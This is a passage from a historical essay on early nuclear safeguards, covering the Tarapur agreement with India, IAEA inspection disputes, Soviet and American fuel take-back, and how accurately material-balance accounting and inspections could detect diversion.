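
The IAEA's first rules also limited how often its inspectors could visit. Measurement errors between two visits were not to exceed 0.2 kilograms of fissile material. According to the IAEA (1960), that meant at most one routine visit a year to a 2,000-kilowatt research reactor using 90 percent fuel, and at most six to a natural-uranium power reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat. The AEC's comprehensive agreements set no such limit, so for small reactors the IAEA was asking for less than the Americans were.

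The charge of discrimination was harder to answer, because the proposed rules would have treated countries unequally. *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), a State Department circular to American embassies, summarizes opponents' arguments in the IAEA's Board of Governors. Soviet-bloc delegates called the rules onerous and scientifically doubtful, and complained that they would apply only to the "atomic have-not countries". India said much the same, but added that it would accept a system that applied to every country alike. The offer was unlikely to commit India to anything, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was going to open its weapons plants.

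In the spring of 1960, 16 members of the IAEA's Board voted for the rules and none against. India, Ceylon and three Soviet-bloc members abstained, and Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) did not take part. At the IAEA's General Conference that September, the opponents voted against the rules and lost 43 to 19. At least eleven of the votes against came from outside the Soviet bloc, including India, Indonesia, Ghana and Yugoslavia. But Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand voted in favor, so the "have-not" countries were divided. In its resolution, the conference told the Board to respect "the principle of non-discrimination" when it negotiated agreements, which could only mean treating alike the countries that sought agreements with the IAEA.

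The American congressman William Bates expressed a similar feeling in April 1965. On learning that no other country had yet volunteered a reactor, he told the witnesses, "I like a little quid pro quo."

### Controls that came with foreign help

India complained more specifically that safeguards came only with foreign supplies. A country that could build its own reactors and mine its own uranium needed no agreement and therefore had no inspectors. Smyth told the committee in 1963 that, in the Indian view, the burden would fall on developing countries because they would have difficulty making their own equipment. India also argued in the IAEA's Board that natural uranium and reactor equipment were now ordinary commercial goods and needed no safeguards, though it accepted in principle that enriched uranium did.

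This distinction mattered because India had uranium ore but no enrichment plant. If inspection came with the reactor, India would have had to admit inspectors to an imported reactor even when it ran on Indian uranium. If inspection came only with enriched fuel, India could import a natural-uranium reactor and run it without inspectors. It already had one such reactor, a 40,000-kilowatt heavy-water reactor that Canada had helped to build. No foreign inspector had the right to check that reactor, which made the plutonium for the 1974 explosion. India was right that the system was unfair, but its remedy would have left more such reactors uninspected.

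### The Tarapur negotiation

India originally planned to fuel Tarapur, a power station on the coast north of Bombay, with natural uranium. In 1961 it was asking companies in several countries for bids, and an American company persuaded it to consider enriched-uranium reactors as well. The two lowest bids were American. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* gives cost as one of the reasons India gave up a French offer. India chose General Electric to build two reactors of 190,000 kilowatts each, and the United States agreed to lend India up to $80 million.

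Negotiations on the agreement for cooperation began in 1962. India was willing to have American inspectors at a station that would run entirely on American fuel. It was much less willing to commit to the IAEA, which did not yet have rules for reactors of this size. Indian officials also wanted the option of keeping the United States involved in inspections for a trial period after any transfer to the IAEA, while the United States wanted the IAEA to have the main responsibility.

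Pastore wrote to Seaborg on February 19, 1963. The month before, the State Department had told the committee that the United States would make a determined effort to get its partners to accept IAEA safeguards. Pastore feared that the agreement would ask India only for "sympathetic consideration" of them, and said that such "pussyfooting" would not further the policy. He wanted a clause requiring India to admit the IAEA once the agency had a suitable system. He argued that the United States was about to help finance a project costing over $100 million, and that if it made an exception for India, other countries would expect one too. He was also concerned about the Soviet Union, because the United States was demanding international inspection as part of any ban on underground nuclear tests.

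Seaborg replied on March 1 that American negotiators had "vigorously pressed" for the principle of IAEA inspection, and that the precise language was still under negotiation. He did not say whether the Americans or the Indians had proposed the weaker wording. Talks resumed in Washington on March 4 with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy program. The Joint Committee followed the safeguards talks closely. It had no vote on the agreement, but James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, later said that the negotiators had had "a little help from the Joint Committee". The IAEA's Board in Vienna also helped by provisionally approving rules for large reactors on June 19. On June 29 the two governments announced that they had largely settled the text, and they signed it on August 8.

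In his letter submitting the agreement to the committee, Seaborg described its safeguards as the same in substance as those in other power agreements, but the wording had changed a good deal. The safeguards article provides for "periodic exchanges of visits" and does not use the word "inspector". It gives "full access" to Tarapur to people named by the United States and to people named by India, although India owned the station and had little need for this right. The Americans could make independent measurements, but promised to keep their access to the minimum that verification required.

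India got more than wording:

- It recorded in the text that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would run on American fuel and plutonium made from it, so it conceded nothing about other imported equipment.
- It could withdraw American material from the agreement by substituting an equal amount of the same type. It could therefore process Tarapur plutonium in a plant whose design the Americans had not reviewed, if it put other plutonium under safeguards.
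- The United States promised not to use any Tarapur plutonium it bought for weapons, and agreed in principle to let the IAEA follow that plutonium into the United States.

Pastore got most of what he wanted on IAEA inspection, but with a long delay. India and the United States agreed in principle to request it once the Agency had suitable rules. India could postpone it until the station reached "reliable full power operation", defined as one year, not counting long shutdowns, after the first 100 hours of continuous running at full power. If the two sides could not agree on terms for the transfer, either could end the agreement, but the United States could do so only if IAEA safeguards, or provisions like India's, had become widespread among its other partners.

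Smyth told the committee that the Americans had recognized "the justice of the Indian position" that India should not be the only country under IAEA safeguards. But they would not count Euratom's exemption against themselves, which Smyth called "a difficult point".

India used most of the delay it had won in moving to IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's rules for large reactors took effect in 1964 and Tarapur began commercial operation in 1969, but India, the United States and the IAEA did not sign their trilateral agreement until 1971. According to the IAEA, India's ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, recalled at the signing that the agency's system had not covered reactors like Tarapur's in 1963. That explains why the 1963 agreement began with American inspectors, but not why they stayed for seven years after the IAEA's rules covered such reactors.

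Pakistan saw the arrangement differently. Dawn's *India now planning to become nuclear power*, a 1963 report from Karachi, described the agreement as "overriding international inspection and control" and reported fears that India would use the reactors to make weapons. The report exaggerated, because the agreement did provide for the IAEA to take over. But American inspectors could reassure only Washington, since Pakistan had no say in choosing them and no right to see what they found.

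### Israel and the choice of inspectors

Representative Price said in April 1965 that, according to the Israeli press, Israel had feared that unfriendly countries in the IAEA would get the agency to propose a series of inspectors whom Israel would have to refuse, and that each refusal would cause embarrassment. A formal right to object to inspectors would not have removed this fear, because the embarrassment would have come from using that right.

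Smyth replied that the IAEA talked informally with a government before naming an inspector, which should make a formal objection unnecessary. The revised rules of 1965 required such consultation. Algie Wells, then the AEC's director of international affairs, had told the committee in 1964 that the IAEA seemed to be moving toward inspectors from neutral countries. The IAEA's list of inspectors that summer had ten nationalities on it, including Swedes, Mexicans and Burmese but no Arabs. It also included a Soviet citizen and a Pakistani, and Pakistan did not recognize Israel. Informal consultation was a reasonable answer as long as the IAEA's director general wanted to avoid a public dispute, and Israel had to trust that he would.

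By the summer of 1964 Israel had yielded on inspection. Its agreement with the United States was expiring, and it asked for a short extension while it approached the IAEA. The United States granted nine months, the shortest extension the AEC had ever submitted to the committee. Israel intended to let the agreement lapse on April 11, 1965, and to get both its fuel and its inspectors through the IAEA.

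In December 1964 Israel reversed its position on fuel and asked to renew the agreement so that it could keep buying uranium directly from the United States. It said it would still accept IAEA inspection of American material. Seaborg told the committee only that Israel had found this to its advantage. When Bates asked why countries did not all buy through the IAEA, Smyth blamed red tape more than cost. American policy required partners to transfer inspection to the IAEA but let them choose their supplier, so the AEC and the State Department agreed to Israel's request.

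Price also asked about press reports that the United States had pressured Israel. Charles Thomas of the State Department said that pressure was "a difficult word to define" and that the Americans had made "a very firm case". Israel's fuel agreement had nine months left to run, which by most definitions put the government under pressure. Still, Israel was giving up little, because the agreement covered the 5,000-kilowatt research reactor at Nahal Soreq and not the larger reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert, built with French help. Israel never accepted IAEA inspection at Dimona, but under a private understanding with the United States it let American scientists visit roughly once a year from 1961 to 1969.

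### Trade secrets

Many IAEA members feared that safeguards could become a cover for commercial espionage. An inspector who checks a fuel factory's accounts may learn how much uranium it wastes, which would help a competitor estimate the factory's costs. In response, the IAEA limited what it could disclose. Under the rule Thomas read to the committee in 1965, the IAEA could publish summary lists of safeguarded items, but it could publish other information from inspections only if its Board decided to and every state directly concerned agreed. Staff members took an oath to observe the Agency's standards of conduct and could be dismissed for breaking it. Smyth added that the rule covered routine reports and did not limit what the Board would hear about a violation.

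Dismissal was a weak deterrent for an inspector who planned to go home and work for a competitor. The protection was probably good enough in 1965, when most inspected reactors were small imports with few secrets. It did not satisfy West Germany or Japan during the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations of the late 1960s, because both were developing their own reactors and fuel plants to sell. The treaty requires safeguards to avoid hampering members' economic or technological development. The IAEA's model agreement under the treaty goes further and limits routine inspection to agreed "strategic points" in each plant.

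### Why some governments preferred American inspectors

India's conduct at Tarapur and Israel's at Dimona suggest that a government resents inspectors from its supplier less than inspectors from an international agency to which it belongs. Indonesia may be another case. It voted against the IAEA's rules in 1960, yet accepted American inspection of a small research reactor. An American inspector who visited in January 1965, when relations between the two countries were close to breaking, was well received and accounted for all the uranium. This evidence is weaker, because Indonesia could not have had the American fuel without the inspector.

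None of these governments left a full explanation in the American records, but the terms they sought suggest several reasons for preferring bilateral safeguards. Under a bilateral agreement, a government knew that the inspectors would be American. The IAEA's inspectors came from about a dozen countries, including Pakistan, whose inspector India would presumably not have welcomed.

Bilateral safeguards were also more private. India and the United States could quietly discuss anything odd that American inspectors found at Tarapur, whereas the IAEA's Board would report a violation to every member and to the United Nations Security Council. Turkey had to take the transfer to its parliament, which made public a matter that officials had been handling between themselves.

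India probably preferred bilateral safeguards to the IAEA's mainly because of status. Accepting IAEA safeguards meant publicly joining the "have-not" countries after years of arguing in Vienna that no such category should exist. A bilateral agreement could treat the two sides as equals, at least on paper. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) reproduces the agreement that India signed with Canada in December 1963, four months after the Tarapur agreement. The 1963 agreement covered Canada's Douglas Point power station as well as the Rajasthan station in India.

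Other governments preferred IAEA safeguards. During the 1960 General Conference, Brazil, Denmark, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and South Vietnam announced that they were negotiating with the United States to transfer their safeguards to the Agency. The United States had been lobbying for its policy, but it did not begin using short renewals as pressure until years later. Japan also wanted to transfer the safeguards in its agreement with Canada, which would leave it with one set of inspectors instead of two.

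Finland and Yugoslavia, which were outside the Western alliance, took their American supplies through the IAEA. Inspections of their laboratories by American officials would have been awkward for both, especially Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia voted against the IAEA's rules in 1960 but accepted them within five years.

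## The case for taking the fuel back

When the supplier takes the fuel back, it controls the material by making the fuel, delivering it, and collecting it after use, so what happens at the reactor in between matters much less. Governments that disliked foreign inspectors had less reason to object to a train that took away their used fuel every year or so.

The argument is strongest for power reactors, because they inevitably make plutonium. The VVER-440, the 440,000-kilowatt reactor that Moscow sold to most of its foreign customers, discharged about 12 tonnes of used fuel a year. *Difficult Legacy* (Cochran, Bowling and Powers, 1996) estimates that each tonne contained about 9 kilograms of plutonium, or about 110 kilograms a year, enough for 18 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. An inspector can only report that this plutonium is still in the storage pond. A supplier that collects the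 fuel after two or three years stops the stock from growing and removes the buyer's civil excuse for building a reprocessing plant. The supplier also gets a simple warning if a government wants to keep a year's fuel, because the government would have to refuse to hand over about a hundred large assemblies.

The Soviet Union came closest to running such a system. The United States wrote many of the same rights into its agreements but got back only a small part of what it exported.

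### The Soviet agreements and China

On January 17, 1955, five months before the first American agreement took effect, Moscow announced that it would supply China and several East European countries with research reactors, particle accelerators and fissile material. *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a study of Soviet nuclear sharing from 1954 to 1958, found that Moscow helped only a few chosen countries. Even allies that had supplied raw materials and workers to the Soviet atomic program had to pay for their reactors.

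China used the offer to start a weapons program. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) show from Chinese and Russian archives that China's leaders approved the program on January 15, two days before the Soviet announcement. In April the two governments agreed on a heavy-water research reactor of up to 10,000 kilowatts, with Soviet fuel. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added help with enrichment, reprocessing and warhead design as a reward for Mao Zedong's support against rivals in Moscow.

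Khrushchev began to have doubts in the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Jinmen without consulting him. In June 1959 he withheld a promised teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Collecting the research reactor's used fuel would not have stopped China's first atomic bomb, because the bomb's uranium came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou that Soviet engineers had helped to design. The broader lesson for Moscow was that a supplier wanting to control fuel had to keep enrichment and reprocessing plants at home.

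Historians generally see China as the turning point, but the evidence is largely timing. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, dates the strict Soviet export policy from 1958 and treats the earlier years as lax. Potter also notes another reading, from Gloria Duffy's article *Soviet Nuclear Exports* (1978), that Khrushchev knew the risk and accepted it in exchange for political benefits. If so, Moscow changed its policy because the benefits disappeared, not because China had taught it about the risk. The earliest return agreement that Cochran and colleagues date is Hungary's, which grew out of a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement, six years after the advisers left China.

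### Eastern Europe and Finland

The Soviet Union enriched the uranium for its customers' power reactors, made it into fuel and delivered it by rail. After the used fuel had cooled for a few years, special trains were to carry it to the Mayak complex in the Urals. The reprocessing plant there opened in 1977, in the same building as the first Soviet plant for extracting weapons plutonium.

The CIA reported around 1979 that all used fuel from East European reactors would go to the Soviet Union except the fuel from Krško in Yugoslavia, which would stay where it was. Krško was the region's only American-designed plant.

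Bulgaria paid nothing for the service until its agreement expired in 1990. Finland, the main customer outside the bloc, sent 13 shipments totaling 280 tonnes between 1981 and the end of 1994, according to Cochran and colleagues. At 9 kilograms of plutonium a tonne, that fuel contained about 2.5 tonnes. Finland did not have to take back any waste, and *Soviet Energy Technologies* reports that the Finns were pleased with the arrangement.

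Moscow also discouraged its customers from making their own fuel. A former head of Czechoslovakia's uranium mines, who left the country in 1970, said that the Soviet Union flatly refused to let the East Europeans do so. Czechoslovakia built one reactor that ran on natural uranium, but Soviet help arrived slowly. The reactor was meant to be finished by 1960 but did not run until December 1972, and by then the Czechs had ordered Soviet reactors that needed enriched fuel. *Soviet Energy Technologies* speculates that Moscow was ambivalent because the project would have let the Czechs use their own uranium without Soviet enrichment.

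Soviet officials also wanted the plutonium. They planned a large fleet of breeder reactors, which needed plutonium to start up, and spent fuel from abroad added to the supply. This makes it hard to tell how much the policy was motivated by nonproliferation, but it made the policy more durable, since Moscow had its own reason to keep collecting the fuel.

The Soviet Union applied no official safeguards to these exports, but take-back was not the only thing that kept Eastern Europe free of nuclear weapons programs. Before 1970 the region had only one small power station, at Rheinsberg in East Germany. When the larger reactors started, from 1973 on, their owners had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to accept IAEA inspectors. Soviet troops were also stationed in several of these countries. Take-back without inspection was therefore hardly tested on its own.

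### Where the fuel stayed

The system broke down even within the Soviet bloc. At Greifswald, on East Germany's Baltic coast, the storage ponds had room for two years' used fuel, and in 1972 the Soviet Union had agreed to collect the fuel within three months of the end of that period. In 1978 Moscow told the East Germans that the railcars were not available. By early 1979 they feared they would not be able to refuel the first two reactors the following year. Reprocessing at Mayak was also behind schedule, and in December 1978 the Soviet energy minister told customers to provide at least five years' storage instead of two. Three more years of storage for two reactors of this size meant about 660 more kilograms of plutonium on the buyer's territory.

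Moscow never collected the used fuel from Lithuania's Ignalina station, although a take-back agreement covered it. Ignalina used the RBMK, a graphite reactor whose fuel contains less plutonium and was not worth reprocessing. Leaving the fuel there did not matter for proliferation while Lithuania was a Soviet republic, but in 1991 the fuel became the property of a new state.

Research reactors were the most serious gap in Soviet fuel returns. Lebedev, in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies*, written for the Russian state company that handles such shipments, says that countries normally did not send this fuel back and that large quantities built up at the reactors. The fuel was originally enriched to between 36 and 90 percent. Moscow was therefore collecting power reactor fuel, which a buyer could use for weapons only after reprocessing tonnes of it, while leaving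 behind smaller amounts of uranium, some of it close to weapon-grade. The Soviet government began converting foreign reactors to less enriched fuel in the 1970s but had not finished when the Soviet Union collapsed.

There is little evidence about whether the Soviet Union took back used fuel from countries outside the bloc. Duffy, working only from public sources, wrote in RAND's *Soviet nuclear energy* that the return of used fuel applied to Libya, which had bought a Soviet research reactor, but Potter could find no second source for this. Soviet officials often told the Americans that return was their general policy, yet as late as 1985 they had not confirmed that it would apply to the power station they were building in Cuba. One option under discussion was to leave the fuel in Cuban ponds for longer than the usual two years.

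Take-back also did not cover exports other than fuel. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India about 200 tons of heavy water for a reactor that ran on natural uranium. India had its own fuel and its own reprocessing plant, so the Soviet Union had no fuel to take back and needed IAEA safeguards like any other supplier. It shipped the first 55 tons that year, but India did not sign the safeguards agreement until November 1977.

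### The American clauses

The early American research agreements provided for the same cycle on a small scale. The AEC kept title to the fuel it leased, so a government that held on to it was keeping American property, which is easier to prove than misuse.

Power agreements allowed the AEC to sell fuel instead, because utilities investing in large plants wanted to own it. For control, the AEC then relied on its say over where the fuel was reprocessed rather than on ownership. It gave up that right for Euratom but still offered to reprocess fuel for Euratom's utilities in its own plants at the prices it charged at home.

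The right to approve reprocessing gave the United States influence for decades after a sale, but it worked best as a means of delay. In 1977 the Carter administration, which opposed commercial reprocessing, tried to keep Japan from starting its new plant at Tokai. Japan had spent years building it, and that September the two governments agreed that the plant could process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. India needed a joint finding with the United States that safeguards would work before it could reprocess fuel from Tarapur. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the United States would not make that finding. It did not take the fuel back either, so the fuel piled up at the station.

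The United States also had an option to buy plutonium that its partners produced beyond their own civil needs. The Euratom Cooperation Act of 1958 authorized the AEC to buy up to 4,100 kilograms from the joint program, about eight years' output at the planned size. In this case, the partners worried that the United States would divert the plutonium to weapons. Eisenhower had announced in November 1956 that the United States would use such plutonium only for peaceful purposes, but critics in Japan objected that their agreement did not include the promise, and the two governments amended it. A supplier that takes plutonium home asks its customers to trust it not to divert the material, though it does not trust them in the same way. The Soviet Union's customers were sending their plutonium to a former weapons plant.

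The strongest right on paper, found in the 1956 Dutch agreement and others like it, allowed the United States to demand everything back after an uncorrected breach. Some newer agreements also commit the United States to pay for what it takes back.

The United States appears never to have used this right, which would be hard to enforce. Used fuel travels in shielded casks weighing many tons, and the reactor's staff would have to help load them. A government that had just broken its agreement would be unlikely to provide that help. A power station could not be shipped back at all. The clause is better understood as legal grounds for stopping further supplies and for rejecting any claim by the offender that it owned the material free of conditions.

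### What returned fuel could reveal

When fuel came back, the supplier could directly measure what remained in it, which no inspector at a foreign reactor could do. Suppose the AEC had shipped fuel containing 20 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment, or 4 kilograms of uranium-235, to a 5,000-kilowatt reactor, and the operator then reported 200 days at full power.

1. The AEC calculates what should come back. That much energy uses up about 1.25 kilograms of uranium-235, most of it by fission, and the rest turns into uranium-236. About 18.9 kilograms of uranium should remain, with 2.75 kilograms of uranium-235 in it, so the enrichment should have fallen to about 14.5 percent.
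2. The reprocessing plant counts the elements, checks their serial numbers against the shipping papers, and dissolves them in acid in a tank of known volume.
3. Technicians stir the solution and take a small sample. They add a known amount of a uranium isotope that the fuel hardly contains, such as uranium-233, and put the mixture through a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. The proportions give both the amount of uranium in the sample and its enrichment.
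4. Multiplying by the volume of the tank gives the total, and the AEC compares it with the calculation.

The total uranium and the enrichment reveal different kinds of cheating. If the enrichment is 14.5 percent but the tank holds only 17 kilograms of uranium, the reactor ran as reported and almost 2 kilograms of uranium are missing. If the enrichment is 17 percent, the fuel produced only a little over half the reported energy, so the logs are false or other fuel produced some of the energy. If the enrichment is 12 percent, the fuel produced about 40 percent more energy than reported, and the operator might have been running the reactor secretly to make plutonium from its own uranium.

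For power reactor fuel, the plant also measures the plutonium, which until then could only be estimated. This measurement completes the batch's material balance, which compares what the supplier sent out with what the reactor consumed and what came back.

The method had weaknesses. Returned fuel would look nearly normal even if the operator had made plutonium in undeclared uranium beside the core. The plant also had to dissolve each country's fuel separately, or its staff could not tell whose fuel was short. Above all, a government that had removed some fuel early could have built a weapon before the rest reached the plant.

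The supplier also had to keep accurate accounts. Potter cites the political scientist George Quester's observation that accounting inside the Soviet Union was loose enough for plant managers to divert material without the central authorities noticing. If that was still true when the Finnish fuel arrived, Moscow was well placed to hold the plutonium but might not have noticed if a kilogram went missing.

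### Custody compared with inspection

Iraq provides the clearest comparison. It had research reactors from France and the Soviet Union, both supplied with highly enriched fuel. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and accounted for the fuel. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to extract the uranium for a bomb. Bombing in January 1991 ended the work before Iraq had separated any significant amount. The inspectors' accounts had been right, but Iraq could still seize the fuel whenever it chose. Lebedev lists the later airlift of used fuel from Baghdad to Russia, under a UN Security Council resolution, as one of the few returns from abroad. If France and the Soviet Union had collected the fuel as Iraq used it, Iraq would still have had the fresh fuel, but much less material overall.

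Inspectors can notice things that take-back would miss, such as a locked room, a shipment from a second supplier or a reactor running at odd hours. Take-back covers only the supplier's own fuel, and only at the end of its use. It would not have revealed Iraq's separate, undeclared enrichment program, which IAEA inspectors also missed before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only declared sites.

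Inspection costs little but hurts the buyer's pride, as India's long argument over Tarapur illustrates. Taking the fuel back spares the buyer's pride and often solves its waste problem, but the supplier has to pay for it. Moscow could bear that expense when it wanted the plutonium and did not have to answer to its own public. By 1995 Russia was charging Hungary $10 million for each shipment. One shipment that January carried about 110 tonnes, which works out to roughly $90 a kilogram.

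Waste became the main obstacle to taking fuel back once voters had a say. Russia's 1991 environmental law banned importing radioactive waste for storage or disposal, but the atomic ministry argued that used fuel was not waste. Chuen reports in *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel* that commercial imports were illegal until July 2001 and that opponents kept protesting afterward. Among the exporting countries, Finland banned exports of nuclear waste in 1994 and ended its shipments in 1996. In the United States, South Carolina went to court in 1994 to keep out foreign research reactor fuel.

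The buyer must also have no reprocessing plant and not want one. Hungary and Finland met this condition, but Britain, France, India and eventually Japan did not. For them, sending fuel away meant giving up plutonium they wanted.

### Bringing research reactor fuel home

Under its original leases, the United States kept ownership of the research reactor fuel it supplied to other countries. By the 1980s, it was instead taking fuel back as a service. GAO's *Return of Spent Nuclear Fuel From Foreign Research Reactors to the United States* (1984) found that the Department of Energy reprocessed the returned fuel at one of two plants, and that the foreign country owned the fuel until it arrived there. Reactor operators could therefore keep their fuel, and most of the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported stayed abroad.

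The department stopped accepting highly enriched fuel at the end of 1988, pending an environmental review, and fuel accumulated at reactors whose owners had expected to send it back. It resumed in May 1996 with an offer to 41 countries that covered about 5,200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 2004 its inspector general reported that the department would probably recover only about half of that and was making no effort to recover another 12,300 kilograms outside the program. The offer closed in 2019 after a ten-year extension, with exceptions for some Japanese reactors. Removals continue case by case, most recently from Venezuela in 2026.

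Russia's program depended on American money. In 1999 its fuel trading company began talks with reactor operators abroad, many of whom wanted to send fuel back and could not pay. The United States agreed to help on condition that the reactors switch to uranium below 20 percent enrichment. The first large shipment, in August 2002, took 48 kilograms of fresh, highly enriched uranium from the Vinča institute near Belgrade.

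Returning used fuel took longer, partly because Russia's 1995 rules on imports did not cover research reactors. Uzbekistan was the first country to return it under the program. It had sent 449 assemblies to Russia between 1974 and 1991, and Lebedev counted 259 more stored at a reactor 137 kilometers from the Afghan border. Four shipments in 2006 removed nearly all of the 259. Bellona (2005), an environmental group, reported that the Department of Energy planned to finish the whole program by 2009 for about $100 million, and that the estimate might not be reliable. The last highly enriched fuel left Poland only in September 2016. By then the program had returned more than 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to Russia.

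Each return still needed the buyer's consent. In November 2009 Libya, which had agreed to give up the last of its Soviet reactor fuel, refused to let the Russian plane take it. According to American diplomatic cables that became public the following year, seven casks containing 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium sat lightly guarded at the Tajoura reactor site near Tripoli for a month while Libya complained about how Washington had treated it. The fuel left in December. Belarus promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium but suspended the plan in August 2011 after the United States imposed new sanctions on it.

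## Could the accounts and inspections reveal a diversion?

Measuring returned fuel was the AEC's most exact check, but the results came years after the fuel had left the United States. Until then, the AEC relied on its partners' records and its own inspectors to notice missing material. This was probably good enough for the small research reactors of the 1950s. At a reactor the size of Yankee, without resident inspectors, the margin of error was roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

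### The material balance

Each partner sent the AEC periodic reports of how much material it had received, used, lost and shipped, and how much it still held. The AEC could then calculate how much material was missing:

M = (B + R + P) − (S + L) − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, R is what arrived, P is any plutonium the reactor made, S is what left, L is what the reactor consumed and the plant lost, and E is the stock found at the end. The IAEA calls M "material unaccounted for", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it the "inventory difference". A positive M means some material is missing.

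Suppose a 5,000-kilowatt research reactor starts a half-year with 20 new fuel elements, each containing 200 grams of uranium-235. Another five arrive, and the reactor runs for 100 days at full power, which uses up about 0.6 kilograms. The books should show 25 elements containing 4.4 kilograms. If inspectors count only 24, they know one is missing without measuring anything. The uncertain figure is the consumption, but a 10 percent error in the power meter would change it by only about 60 grams. At a site that holds only separate items like these, both agencies expect M to be exactly zero. In January 1965 an inspector accounted for everything at Indonesia's American reactor, which had only about 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

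A fuel plant is harder to check because its workers turn uranium into powder, metal and scrap. Some uranium sticks in pipes and furnaces or leaves with the waste, and every weighing has a small error, so M is rarely zero even if everyone is honest. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA expects an error in the balance of about 0.3 percent for a uranium fuel plant, 1 percent for plutonium in a reprocessing plant and 25 percent for a waste store.

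Suppose a foreign plant makes research reactor fuel from highly enriched American uranium and receives 100 kilograms of uranium-235 in half a year. The table compares the plant's accounts when nobody takes anything and when the government secretly takes 2 kilograms.

| Kilograms of uranium-235 | Nothing taken | 2 kilograms taken |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Receipts, as the plant reports them | 100.0 | 99.4 |
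| Fuel shipped | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Declared losses | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Stock expected from the books | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| Stock found | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| Unaccounted for | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.3 percent on 100 kilograms is 0.3 kilograms, so a difference of 0.5 kilograms would not greatly alarm an inspector. The government has hidden 0.6 kilograms by understating how much uranium arrived, 1.2 by exaggerating its losses, and 0.2 within the ordinary error. At this rate it would need about six years to collect 25 kilograms, the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb.

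The AEC checked for the first two tricks. It had measured the uranium before shipping it, so its inspectors would have asked about the missing 0.6 kilograms. They also compared declared losses with past losses in similar processes, and this plant declared more than double its real losses. The IAEA's 1961 rules gave a country 48 hours to report any loss above the level the agency had accepted as normal for the plant. But a government that exaggerated its losses from the start could have made the false level look normal.

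### Estimates of what could go unnoticed

In 1958 Canada, Britain and the United States agreed that each would write a paper on how to safeguard nuclear exports. Canada's secret paper, *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (Canadian Mission to the IAEA, 1958), reported a suggestion that auditing a reactor complex's operating records might detect a diversion of 25 percent. A full-time resident staff might at best detect a diversion of about 2 percent. The Canadians thought that audits combined with spot checks by traveling inspectors could not reliably detect a diversion smaller than 5 to 10 percent.

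The AEC's staff gave a similar best figure in papers prepared for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1965. Postwar studies of disarmament controls had found that a very intensive inspection system, with many inspectors and much equipment, could come close to the accuracy of the measurements themselves, generally 2 or 3 percent. The staff doubted that inspectors could be certain of detecting every diversion even if they ran the plant themselves.

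Plutonium was especially hard to account for because nobody could weigh it inside the fuel. The Canadians noted that even when an operator knew the amount of uranium, the reactor's power and how long the fuel had been in it, the calculated amount of plutonium was often off by more than 5 percent.

The next table applies the Canadian percentages to four reactors. The first runs on 20 percent enriched fuel and is the size that several early customers bought. NRX was a large Canadian research reactor, and CANDU was a planned Canadian power reactor that would produce 800,000 kilowatts of heat, compared with 600,000 at Yankee.

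| Kilograms of plutonium a year | Total made | Could escape a records audit (25%) | Could escape audit and spot checks (5–10%) | Could escape resident inspectors (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000-kilowatt research reactor | 0.04 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| NRX | 9 | 2.3 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.2 |
| Yankee | 100 | 25 | 5–10 | 2 |
| CANDU | 185 | 46 | 9–19 | 4 |

The Canadians assumed a bomb needed 10 kilograms of plutonium, and Fasick later told the Senate it needed 5 to 10. Inspections of any kind mattered little at the small research reactor, which would not have made enough plutonium for a bomb in a century. At NRX, a government that took 5 percent of the plutonium would have needed about 20 years to collect 10 kilograms. At Yankee, a government that evaded audits and spot checks could have taken enough for a bomb in six months to two years. Even with resident inspectors, it could have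 done so in two and a half to five years. For CANDU, the Canadians thought resident inspectors might still miss enough plutonium for one bomb every two years, although their own figures give nearly three.

The Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion was closely modeled on NRX. Audits and spot checks there would have made secret diversion very slow. Without inspectors, India could use all the plutonium the reactor made.

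These percentages are rough. The Canadians gave no source for the 25 and 2 percent figures, and neither they nor the AEC's staff said how likely an inspector was to catch a diversion of a given size. Detecting a 25 percent diversion nine times out of ten is very different from detecting it half the time.

The percentages also make the plutonium at a power reactor look easier to divert than it was. Until someone dissolved the fuel, the plutonium stayed inside large assemblies that an inspector could count. Each assembly from the Soviet VVER-440, for example, contained roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium, so a government that wanted 6 kilograms would have had to remove about six assemblies and replace them with convincing dummies. Counting intact assemblies could therefore expose a much smaller diversion than the table suggests.

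The estimates apply much better to reprocessing plants, where plutonium becomes a liquid and then a powder. Sharpe (1969), who was responsible for the IAEA's inspections in the Americas and Africa, wrote in *Nuclear Safeguards* that control was a "formidable" problem because plutonium was becoming available at an increasing rate and in a fairly accessible form. The problem has grown as plants have become larger. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms for a bomb. Drawing up a balance every month reduces the error on each balance to about 7 kilograms, which is one reason modern plants keep almost continuous accounts.

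### How much detection was enough

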